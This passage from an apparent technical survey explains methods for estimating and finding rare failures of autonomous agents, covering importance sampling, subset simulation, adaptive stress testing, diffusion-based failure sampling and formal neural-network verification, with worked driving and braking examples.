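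The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, as long as the tests include every situation in which the agent can fail. The estimate from a single experiment can still be badly wrong. Suppose the agent also crashes on one dry trip in 5,000, so that its true crash rate is 3 in 10,000. The 500 dry tests would contain no crash about 90 per cent of the time, and the tester would then report roughly 1 in 10,000. If one dry crash did occur, its weight would be 1.998, almost a thousand times that of an icy crash, and the estimate would rise to about 21 in 10,000. Importance sampling therefore works well only when the tester has a good idea of which situations make the agent fail.

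This method does not always need a simulator to test a treatment agent. A tester can show the agent recorded patients with high blood pressure more often than they occur, check each recommended dose against a limit, and reweight the violations to correct for the oversampling. This estimates how often the agent recommends a forbidden dose, but not how often patients die. Researchers reweight hospital records in a similar way to estimate outcomes under a new policy.

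### Learning from weaker agents

A neural network may fail in situations that look harmless to people, not only in obvious hazards such as ice. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained a second network to predict where an agent would fail. Their study is the founding work on estimating rare failures of reinforcement learning agents. They tested agents that kept a simulated body standing and agents that drove alone in TORCS, a racing simulator. Twelve numbers described the shape of each randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

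A predictor needs many examples of failure, but a well-trained agent rarely fails. After about 300,000 training runs, the standing agent typically fell once in 110,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from the agent's training, when it failed more often. Their predictor took in the starting situation and how far training had progressed, and estimated the probability of failure, f(x).

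To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 random tracks and ran the agent only on the track with the highest predicted risk. If the agent did not crash, the program drew another 1,000. The median search took 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Across five driving agents, the method reduced the number of runs by a factor of 65 to 250, with a median of 198. The expected search time fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, plus about five minutes to train the predictor. For the standing agents, the median reduction in runs was 3,100-fold.

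The team also tried the simpler method of repeating the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This found no failures in driving, because fewer than 20 of those earlier tracks could occur in ordinary testing and the agent now handled all of them.

Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the tests must cover every important kind of failure. For this Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling with a square-root rule. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of u(x)²f(x)/t(x) over all situations, and this sum is smallest when

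t(x) is proportional to u(x) × √f(x)

If two tracks are equally common, and the agent crashes once in 100 runs on the first and once in 10,000 on the second, the first should get ten times as many tests, although it is a hundred times as dangerous. In the ice example with occasional dry crashes, the rule would put only about 2 per cent of the tests on ice. Dry trips are so common that they cause two-thirds of the crashes, so a tester who concentrated on ice would miss most of the risk.

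The program draws an ordinary situation, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. It runs the simulator only for the situations it keeps, so discarding the rest takes almost no computation. It weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x).

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. The predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the standing agent. The 14-fold saving for driving is much smaller than the 198-fold saving in finding a single crash, because a search can be limited to the worst tracks. A factor of three is a loose standard. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, any estimate between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 333 would count as correct.

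The method assumes that strong agents fail in much the same situations as weak ones. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final agent fails, as long as it ranks the situations correctly and gets their relative risks about right. But training may remove all the early failures and leave one that the weak agents never showed. The predictor would give that situation a low risk, the program would rarely test it, and the estimate would usually be too low, as with the dry crashes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but the random tests will catch a neglected failure only if it is fairly common.

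A more recent method corrects the predictor during testing. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a predictor on a substitute agent and then retrain it on results from the real one. They also choose a fixed share of the tests at random from ordinary situations. If that share is 20 per cent, no test can have a weight above 5, which limits how much a failure the predictor missed can distort the estimate.

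They tried this on agents in two cooperative games and on a two-legged walker, all common simulated environments in reinforcement learning research. After 150,000 tests, the predictor's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it picks out failures, rose from 0.12 to 0.59 in one game, but only from 0.08 to 0.16 in the other and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker. A second version, for small test budgets, combines three ready-made predictors and did better after 10,000 tests. However, one of those three came from the agent under test, an advantage that a tester with a new agent would not have. The main experiments measured the predictor's quality, not the accuracy of an estimated failure rate.

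### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. Suppose the gap falls below two metres in 10 per cent of ordinary trips, below one metre in 10 per cent of those, and below 30 centimetres in 10 per cent of those, and that 10 per cent of the trips that remain end in a crash. The crash probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

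The tester begins with, say, 1,000 ordinary trips and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among these 100 becomes the first threshold. To get more trips below it, the program uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to the 100 trips, such as making the car in front brake slightly earlier. It accepts changes in a way that preserves how common each situation is in ordinary traffic, and rejects any that take the gap back above the threshold. The program then keeps the tenth of the new trips with the smallest gaps and repeats the process until crashes are common. Four steps would take about 4,000 runs, and the same number of ordinary runs would produce an average of 0.4 crashes.

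The score has to reflect how close a run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation because their tests recorded only whether the agent had failed, and so could not distinguish a near miss from an easy run. A dosing requirement can have the same problem. Jia and colleagues' sepsis agent chose among only five vasopressor levels, so a score based on its recommended dose would have very few steps between safe and dangerous. Making small changes to runs can also miss a failure that is very different from any near miss, such as a crash caused by an unusual road sign on an otherwise empty road.

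### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In the TORCS tests, the program chose the track but changed nothing once the agent was driving. On a real road, danger often comes from what other drivers do during the trip. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to other drivers' manoeuvres. It uses reinforcement learning to train the tester, which controls the surrounding traffic, while the vehicle under test can use any method. Adaptive stress testing also trains a tester by reinforcement learning, but to find likely failures rather than estimate their rate.

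Most of the time, the surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the tester makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous. If a driver would naturally cut in with probability 1 in 10,000 and the tester raises this to 1 in 10, the cut-in multiplies the trip's weight by 0.001. The tester's reward penalises crashes that have large weights, because these add most to the variance of the estimate. A crash has a large weight if it is fairly likely in real traffic but the tester seldom causes it, so the tester learns to cause such crashes more often.

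Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because, as Liu and Feng explained, almost all the experience is unrelated to crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense. In a simpler task, where the tester only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

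In the main simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million trips in natural traffic and once in 312 trips in the trained traffic. After reweighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate. Reaching a set precision took 190 million trips in natural traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. These figures exclude the work of training the traffic. Without retraining, the same traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic. Across their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Some of the experiments used a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a test track with virtual traffic.

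One variant of the tester, which learned only from its own latest manoeuvres, underestimated the true crash rate once trained. It had looked successful because the crash rate rose sharply during training. The team solved the problem by using a fixed policy to collect the training data.

### What industry testers say

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a large car company. The papers concerned end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model, not necessarily trained by reinforcement learning, handles most of the driving task. One paper used subset simulation to estimate how often a driving system fails while following another car. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables. Following a car involves only a few speeds and distances,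 while a busy junction has many road users who can each move in many ways.

The practitioners also doubted whether many of the generated scenarios were realistic. Much of their testing replays recorded drives, which they cannot freely alter, so methods that need thousands of new variations do not fit their present tools. They were more positive about a method that uses reinforcement learning to coordinate the surrounding vehicles, partly because their company was working on planners trained with reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues studied only one company, and the participants judged the methods from summaries of the papers without trying them.

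Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Working with the supplier Continental, they reviewed ways to reduce the test driving that carmakers do under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. Their example was an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, not a reinforcement learning agent. They found that every method had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. This is consistent with the large savings in simulation, which are reductions in the number of runs needed to measure a failure rate inside the simulator. The developer must still show that the real rate is similar.

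### When the assumed situations are wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of situations, but it relies on u(x), the assumed frequency of each situation in real use. If the driving agent is deployed in a colder city where 1 per cent of trips are icy, its true crash rate rises to 1 in 1,000. A tester who still assumes 0.1 per cent will report 1 in 10,000. Running a million more tests would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not correct the error caused by the wrong u(x).

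This error is easy to correct once someone notices it. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall failure probability by multiplying the failure rate in each class of situation by how often that class occurs, then adding the results. The tester already knows that the agent crashes on 10 per cent of icy trips, and can multiply this by the new frequency of ice without running another test. The correction works only if the ice is similar in both cities. Thin ice at night may be much more dangerous than packed snow, so a crash rate averaged over both would not apply in a city with a different mix. Similarly, if a dosing agent's errors all concern patients with one uncommon condition, and that condition is four times as common at a specialist hospital, the agent will harm patients there four times as often.

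The frequencies that matter most are also the hardest to measure. Popov and colleagues model a drive as a series of moves between eight states, defined by whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going fast, and whether it must brake for a hazard. They estimated the rates of these moves from recorded human driving, but the move from driving fast through a junction to braking there for a hazard occurred only twice in their data. That move leads to one of the two states in which a serious accident can happen in the model. Feng and colleagues also depend on recorded driving. Their estimate is unbiased relative to their model of natural traffic, so if a dangerous behaviour is too rare in the model, it will also be too rare in the estimate.

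An inaccurate simulator causes the same kind of error. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests, a rate of 3.4 per cent. A first simulator gives 2.25 per cent, and an improved one gives 2.9 per cent, close enough to pass their test of agreement. The tester then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98. That interval reflects only random error within the simulator. The 500 road tests are compatible with a true rate from about 1.8 to 5 per cent, and the 50,000 simulations do not narrow that range unless the tester has other reasons to trust the simulator.

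Near misses are common enough to compare between simulation and road tests, but rarer failures may not be. If a failure happens once in a million trips, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain none, and simulators with very different crash rates would all seem consistent with the road results. Zhao and colleagues therefore want developers to combine such comparisons with evidence about the simulator itself, including the accuracy of its physical models and the quality of its development.

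## Searching simulations for driving failures

To repair a driving agent, a developer needs particular trips on which it fails, not just a failure rate, and can search for those trips directly. Unlike importance sampling, a search does not have to recover the true failure rate afterwards, so the developer can make the simulated traffic as hostile as necessary. But a hostile enough simulation will make any vehicle crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, so they search for the most likely crash.

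### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing runs the driving system under test, which can be of any kind, in a simulator with a tester, a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are disturbances. A disturbance might be an error in where the car perceives a pedestrian to be, or a change in the pedestrian's walking speed.

At each time step the tester chooses a disturbance, the driving system reacts to what it perceives, and the simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second. The run ends when the car crashes or time runs out. Over hundreds or thousands of runs, the tester learns which disturbances earn the highest total reward. In a common version, it receives

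- log p(x) at each step, where p(x) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the chosen disturbance x
- 0 when a run ends in a crash
- −α − c × d when a run ends without a crash, where d is the smallest distance between the car and the nearest road user

The logarithm of a probability falls as an event becomes less likely, so the tester loses points for every unusual disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum over a run measures how likely the whole sequence is. The constant α is a large penalty for failing to cause a crash. The term c × d penalizes a near miss less than a wide one, which helps the tester learn before it has caused any crash.

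Suppose a run has three steps. At each step the car's sensors make no error with probability 0.9, a small error with probability 0.09 and a large one with probability 0.01. A single large error causes a crash, and so do three small ones in a row. A sequence with one large error and no small ones has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.0081, and earns −4.8 points. Three small errors have probability of about 0.0007 and earn −7.2, so the large error scores higher. But a run with no errors earns −0.3, so the tester will learn to introduce none unless the penalty for not crashing is more than about 4.5 points.

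Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They also made a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. This can reveal whether a software update has introduced a new weakness.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The tester controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic at a safe distance, which the researchers had modified to stop for pedestrians. The modified formula ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the tester learned to exploit this. The researchers knew their driver was unsafe, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can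 find an existing weakness.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A tester can settle on one reliable way to cause a crash and miss others. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) instead try to reproduce the whole range of likely failures. They use a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, which learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Their model generates complete sequences of disturbances.

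The program starts with random disturbance sequences, sampled at the frequency they would have in use, and runs each in the simulator. It scores each run by how close it came to failure, for example by the smallest gap between two vehicles. It then sets a threshold that a fixed share of the runs fall below, such as the most dangerous 30 or 50 per cent, and trains the diffusion model on those runs. The model also receives each run's score, so the program can later use it to generate sequences aimed at a smaller gap than any in its training data. The program runs the new sequences, lowers the threshold, retrains the model on all runs so far that fall below it, and repeats until the threshold reaches failure. Subset simulation approaches failure in similar stages, but makes small changes to earlier runs instead of training a generator.

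Delecki and colleagues compared the method with adaptive stress testing on five problems, including a car at a junction, a lunar lander and an automatic system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. None of the tested systems used reinforcement learning. To find out what real failures looked like, the team ran plain simulations until they had 1,000 failures for each problem. For the lander, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

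On the lander, stress testing caused a failure in 91 per cent of runs and diffusion sampling in 67 per cent. But the failures from diffusion sampling resembled 88 per cent of the real ones, compared with 3 per cent for stress testing. On the F-16, the figures were 98 per cent for diffusion sampling and 0.2 per cent for stress testing. Fixing only the failures that stress testing found would have left almost all the real ones in place.

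### A commercial truck planner

Until recently, researchers had tried both methods almost entirely on simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, applied them to a commercial self-driving truck system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Only the tester uses reinforcement learning. The truck's planner instead samples possible paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, and refines the choice by mathematical optimisation.

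In the main scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while the tester adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. For a car 50 metres ahead, the assumed errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and a little over 20 centimetres sideways. In plain simulations, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed 40 per cent of the time and the commercial planner never crashed.

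| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 300 runs came after 1,000 training runs for each method. The tester had learned to choose errors that cause collisions, so the 94.6 per cent is not the truck's crash rate. Diffusion sampling found only nine collisions, but the errors that caused them were far more likely (a log-probability closer to zero means a more likely sequence). Warner and colleagues report that these errors were about as likely as ordinary random noise. However, very few noise sequences have a pattern that makes the truck crash, so none of 2,000 random sequences caused a collision. The two averages are only roughly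 comparable, because each total stops at the collision, so later collisions have more terms in their totals.

Diffusion sampling may have produced few collisions because its training was short. Delecki and colleagues gave it 50,000 to 100,000 runs. In stress testing, the penalty α affects both how often the tester succeeds and how far-fetched its errors are. In preliminary tests, raising α from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72 to 96 per cent but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360.

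Warner and colleagues then asked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. They calculated the braking needed to prevent each one and compared it with the truck's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Preventing four of the collisions would have required harder braking than that, so the team classed those four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures.

This criterion probably undercounts planner failures. A collision can become unavoidable because the truck brakes too late, and the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Some of the four may therefore be planner failures too. But the planner was using false positions in all nine cases, so better sensors alone might have prevented some of them.

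### Unavoidable and repeated crashes

The most likely crash is often one the car could not have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested two cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model at a crossing with two pedestrians. Stress testing returned 25 failures, the maximum they asked for. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

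Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the tester's reward. One counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the run. Most crashes found with the ordinary reward in this experiment were not the car's fault, but with the new reward the car behaved improperly in every recorded crash, usually for more than a quarter of the time. This result depends on the values used in the rules. They set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly, and a longer reaction time would excuse more crashes.

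The other change gave the tester a bonus for crashes in which the road users took different paths from those in earlier crashes. The 25 failures then included four in which the leading car did not brake enough and six in which the second car came too close to the first. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and suggested combining them.

Crashes that follow different paths and look quite different can still come from a single fault. Conversely, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *SPHINX* that two crashes can receive the same score even if one comes from recognising a vehicle too late and the other from paying attention to the wrong part of the road. To find common causes, Warner and colleagues sorted the error patterns behind 300 stress-testing failures into three groups and reconstructed a typical pattern for each, since engineers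 can investigate three typical failures much more easily than 300 individual ones. Replaying these patterns caused collisions again, both in the original scenario and in similar ones.

Unavoidable crashes can also make a good system look bad. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this false rejection in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore how hard the vehicle can brake or accelerate, and so include situations that no driver could handle.

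### Retraining a driver on its failures

*Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) tested a driver that was itself a reinforcement learning agent. The agent controlled the accelerator and brake while following another car on a straight motorway. Four numbers defined each scenario: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and the front car's target speed.

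After each round of training, the team ran 8,192 test scenarios and added them to a library. In the next round, half of the training scenarios were random and half came from the library, with the latest tests appearing most often. The team did this for three rounds after the initial training, using a different search method for each agent. They then tested the final agents on 1,000 risky scenarios, in which the cars at some point came within five seconds of colliding at their current speeds.

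| How the team chose the test scenarios | Collisions in 1,000 risky scenarios |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
| Cross-entropy method | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, clearly did best. The comparison somewhat favours the last three methods in the table because Dagdanov and colleagues also used them to find the 1,000 risky scenarios, so the agents trained with these methods had practised on similar situations.

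The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula, had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, although it often came closer to the car in front. It could brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so a collision was avoidable within that limit in every scenario, including the 27 in which the best agent crashed.

Harder scenarios are poor training material if the agent cannot avoid the crash. Every action then leads to the same large penalty, so the agent cannot learn which action was better and may become too cautious everywhere. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a reinforcement learning agent that steers, accelerates and brakes in scenes reconstructed from Waymo's recorded traffic. A generator changes the path of one nearby vehicle to make a collision likely. A rule-based expert driver then tries the scenario, which counts as solvable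 if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

Mei and colleagues trained the generator to prefer solvable scenarios. The number of unsolvable ones fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent of the total to 0.1 per cent. The scenarios remained about as dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision changing only from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. A second network estimates how likely the current agent is to succeed in each scenario, and training concentrates on the scenarios where the agent will probably fail. This network is similar in purpose to Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor. Mei and colleagues report that the whole method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the alternatives, and that the agent crashed less often in both ordinary and hostile traffic.

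The expert's success proves that a safe path existed, but the expert knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. A driver without that knowledge might have no good reason to choose the safe path in time. An expert's failure is only weak evidence that a scenario is impossible, since a better driver might have managed it. The generator may therefore learn to avoid some of the most instructive cases.

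Developers now apply the same idea to large driving models that combine vision and language. *RefineDrive* (2026) collects a model's at-fault collisions and departures from the road, trains the model on corrected versions, and then continues with reinforcement learning. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that adds new road users to reconstructed real scenes and uses the failures from each training round to decide which scenes to create next. Do and colleagues diagnose failures before retraining. Their program records which parts of the image influenced the driving policy, how uncertain its decisions were and how steadily it drove. A vision-language model then generates a possible explanation for the failure, and a language model generates scenarios that target that weakness. A plausible diagnosis can be wrong, so better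 driving on new tests is stronger evidence than the explanation.

### From the simulator to the road

A tester trained to cause crashes will also exploit mistakes in the simulator. Do and colleagues warn that a scenario generator may find loopholes that raise its score without revealing a real weakness. For example, if simulated tyres grip too little in bends, the tester may keep sending the car into them.

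One way to keep scenarios realistic is to change as little as possible. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts from crash-free simulated trips and uses the vehicles' positions and speeds to find near misses. The program cuts out a short period around each near miss and changes one nearby road user, for example by swapping a car for a faster model. It found 38 per cent more failures than an earlier failure predictor and 129 per cent more than choosing moments at random. The program checks that a new vehicle fits into the gap, but also draws steering angles at random from the full range the simulator accepts. Such scenarios are physically possible in the simulator, though they may be very rare on real roads.

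Real truck sensors are expensive to characterise, and Warner and colleagues did not measure their errors. They treated their noise model as an upper limit and argued that a truck with more accurate sensors should be at least as safe as their tests suggest. This argument is based on the size of the errors, not their pattern over time. If each error is independent, 20 in a row in the same direction will happen about once in 500,000 sequences, but a badly aligned sensor would produce such a run on every trip. Delecki and colleagues found that a steady offset of this kind made their lunar lander fail, so a sensor with small but persistent errors could be more dangerous than one with larger random errors.

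The choice of disturbances also limits what a search can find. The truck tester could move the perceived position of a car, but it could not make the car disappear from view or put a closure sign on a ramp. Searching with those disturbances would not have revealed the fault that sent Waymo's taxis into construction zones. Warner and colleagues state that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality. A developer can narrow that gap by recreating the most important failures on a test track, although this checks only failures the simulator has already produced.

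### When a search finds nothing

In the truck study, 2,000 runs of plain simulation produced no collisions. By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate below about 1 in 670 runs, provided that the scenario and noise are realistic. This is modest assurance for a manoeuvre as common as a cut-in.

If the stress tester had found nothing in 2,000 runs, no such calculation would apply, because the tester chooses its own disturbances and may have concentrated on the wrong ones. Its success can also depend heavily on its settings. In preliminary tests by Warner and colleagues, the tester caused collisions in 96 per cent of runs at its default learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each batch of experience. At roughly three times or one-sixth of that rate, it caused collisions in 3 per cent of runs. The planner was the same each time, so a developer with a poorly tuned tester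 could easily have thought the planner much safer than it was.

Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available driving systems and found that most could pass a hard test but fail an easier one. For example, a car might stop safely for a vehicle that pulls out 20 metres ahead, but try to pass one that pulls out at 30 metres and hit it. Most systems could also complete a manoeuvre from its starting point but fail when they began partway through it. A search that tries only extreme cases can miss both kinds of failure.

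Le and colleagues give a probabilistic guarantee that their combination of search and model checking will find violations, but the guarantee holds only if their simplified graph covers every state the agent can reach.

A search that finds no failures is more informative if the developer first runs it on a version of the software with known faults. If the search misses those faults, finding none in the new version is little evidence that it is safe. If the search finds them, the new version is probably free of faults of the same kind, but it may have other kinds. To rule out a failure completely, the developer needs a proof that covers every input in a stated range.

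## Checking one decision across every input in a range

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a trained network, a range for each of its inputs, and a forbidden output. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in those ranges leads to the forbidden output. If one does, the verifier can return it as a counterexample. Ordinary testing cannot check every input, because even one measurement, such as a distance that can fall anywhere between 8 and 10 metres, has infinitely many possible values.

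### A braking decision

Suppose a driving agent is approaching a stopped car and must either brake or accelerate. Its network reads the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and computes

h = max(0, v − 0.5d)

The score for braking is 2h, the score for accelerating is h + 3, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. The agent is required to brake whenever d is between 8 and 10 and v is between 9 and 11.

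Within these ranges, h is at least 9 − 5 = 4 and at most 11 − 4 = 7. The brake score, 2h, therefore lies between 8 and 14, and the accelerate score, h + 3, lies between 7 and 10. These score ranges overlap, so they are not enough to tell which score is higher. They include an accelerate score of 10 and a brake score of 8, but these cannot occur together because the first requires h = 7 and the second requires h = 4. Subtracting the accelerate formula from the brake formula uses the same h in both and gives 2h − (h + 3) = h − 3, which is at least 1, so braking always scores higher.

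Now suppose the distance can be up to 14 metres. At 14 metres and 9 metres per second, h is 2, the brake score is 4 and the accelerate score is 5, so the agent accelerates. This is a counterexample, so the requirement is false for the wider range.

### Exact solvers and bound propagation

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. An exact solver writes the network as linear equations with a choice between these two cases for every unit, then searches the choices until it finds a violation or has ruled them all out. Exact solvers are sound and complete, so with enough time they always reach a correct answer.

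Checking can take an extremely long time because a network with 192 units has up to 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations of cases. Solvers can skip most of them, but Landers and Doryab note that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly, and no one has found such a method.

Bound propagation instead passes ranges through the network layer by layer, as in the calculation that gave 8 to 14 and 7 to 10. It is fast and sound but incomplete, because the approximation alone can make the ranges overlap. Better tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of numbers, so shared terms can cancel, as they did in h − 3.

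A verifier can also split the input range. Cutting both d and v into four equal parts gives 16 pieces. In the most difficult piece, d is between 9.5 and 10, v is between 9 and 9.5, and h is between 4 and 4.75. The brake score is then at least 8 and the accelerate score at most 7.75, so even plain ranges are enough to prove that the agent brakes. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

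The leading tools combine these methods. For example, α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are inconclusive. It won the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

Rounding can undermine even a finished proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and created a separate class for counterexamples whose outputs missed the target by up to 0.0001. A developer can guard against rounding by proving a slightly stricter requirement, for example that the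 brake score is always higher by at least 0.01.

### Measuring how much of a range is unsafe

A counterexample shows that the agent fails somewhere in the range, but not on how much of it. If d can reach 14 metres, the braking agent accelerates wherever v − 0.5d is below 3. On a graph of speed against distance, these inputs form a triangle covering one-twelfth of the range, so the violation rate is 8.3 per cent.

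Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced this measure in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), along with ProVe, a program that computes it. ProVe labels each piece of the input range safe, unsafe or undecided, and keeps splitting the undecided pieces until they reach a chosen minimum size. They compared six aircraft collision-avoidance agents trained by reinforcement learning, all of which had reached the maximum reward. The agents' violation rates ranged from about 5 to 50 per cent on two rules against turning towards a nearby aircraft. The estimated collision rate in a set of dangerous encounters was 0.72 per cent for the agent with the lowest violation rate and 14.21 per cent for the one with the highest.

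The violation rate can be lower than the real probability of failure. Corsi and colleagues call it an upper bound, but their evidence is a pole-balancing task in which the agent rarely visited the unsafe states. If most cars approached at 13 metres and 9 metres per second, the braking agent would fail on most approaches, although only one-twelfth of the range is unsafe. To turn a violation rate into a failure probability, a tester must weight each input by how often it occurs in use.

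Counting unsafe inputs exactly soon becomes impractical. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that the task is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as finding one unsafe input. An exact count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

Their faster program, CountingProVe, finds some violations by sampling and cuts the range so that about half of them lie on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count the violations exactly, then scales the count up to the whole range. It also reduces each estimate slightly, so that a single run overestimates the violation rate with a probability of at most 2^(−0.02), or 98.6 per cent. Because that guarantee is very weak, the program takes the lowest of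 350 runs. The chance that all of them are too high is at most 2^(−7), or less than 1 per cent, so the lowest is a reliable lower limit. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. For one aircraft network, the program put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours.

ε-ProVe, from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, maps the safe regions. It tries 3,500 random inputs in each piece and labels the piece safe if all of them pass. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the team can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of each such piece is unsafe. On one small network this took 0.4 seconds, compared with 234 minutes for the exact method.

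But 0.5 per cent is one input in 200. If one input in 10,000 led to a lethal dose, a sample of 3,500 random inputs would include none of these about 70 per cent of the time, and ε-ProVe would then label the piece safe. A developer can use the map to see where to retrain an agent, but not to rule out a rare harmful action.

### A parking agent checked with Marabou

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the open-source verifier Marabou on an agent that parks a simulated Audi and succeeds in 96 per cent of attempts. Five times a second, the agent reads 61 laser distance measurements and some vehicle signals, along with the readings from the previous four frames, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear.

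The team took one moment from each of three successful parking runs and defined two dangerous outputs for each moment. All six definitions also required the brake to be almost fully released.

| Scene | Dangerous outputs |
|---|---|
| Cars on both sides of the parking space | Forward at 0.9 throttle or more, steering sharply left; the same, steering sharply right |
| A car behind | Reversing at 0.05 to 0.5 throttle; reversing at 0.75 throttle or more |
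| Two cars on the left | Forward at 0.25 throttle or more, steering sharply left; reversing at 0.25 throttle or more, steering sharply right |

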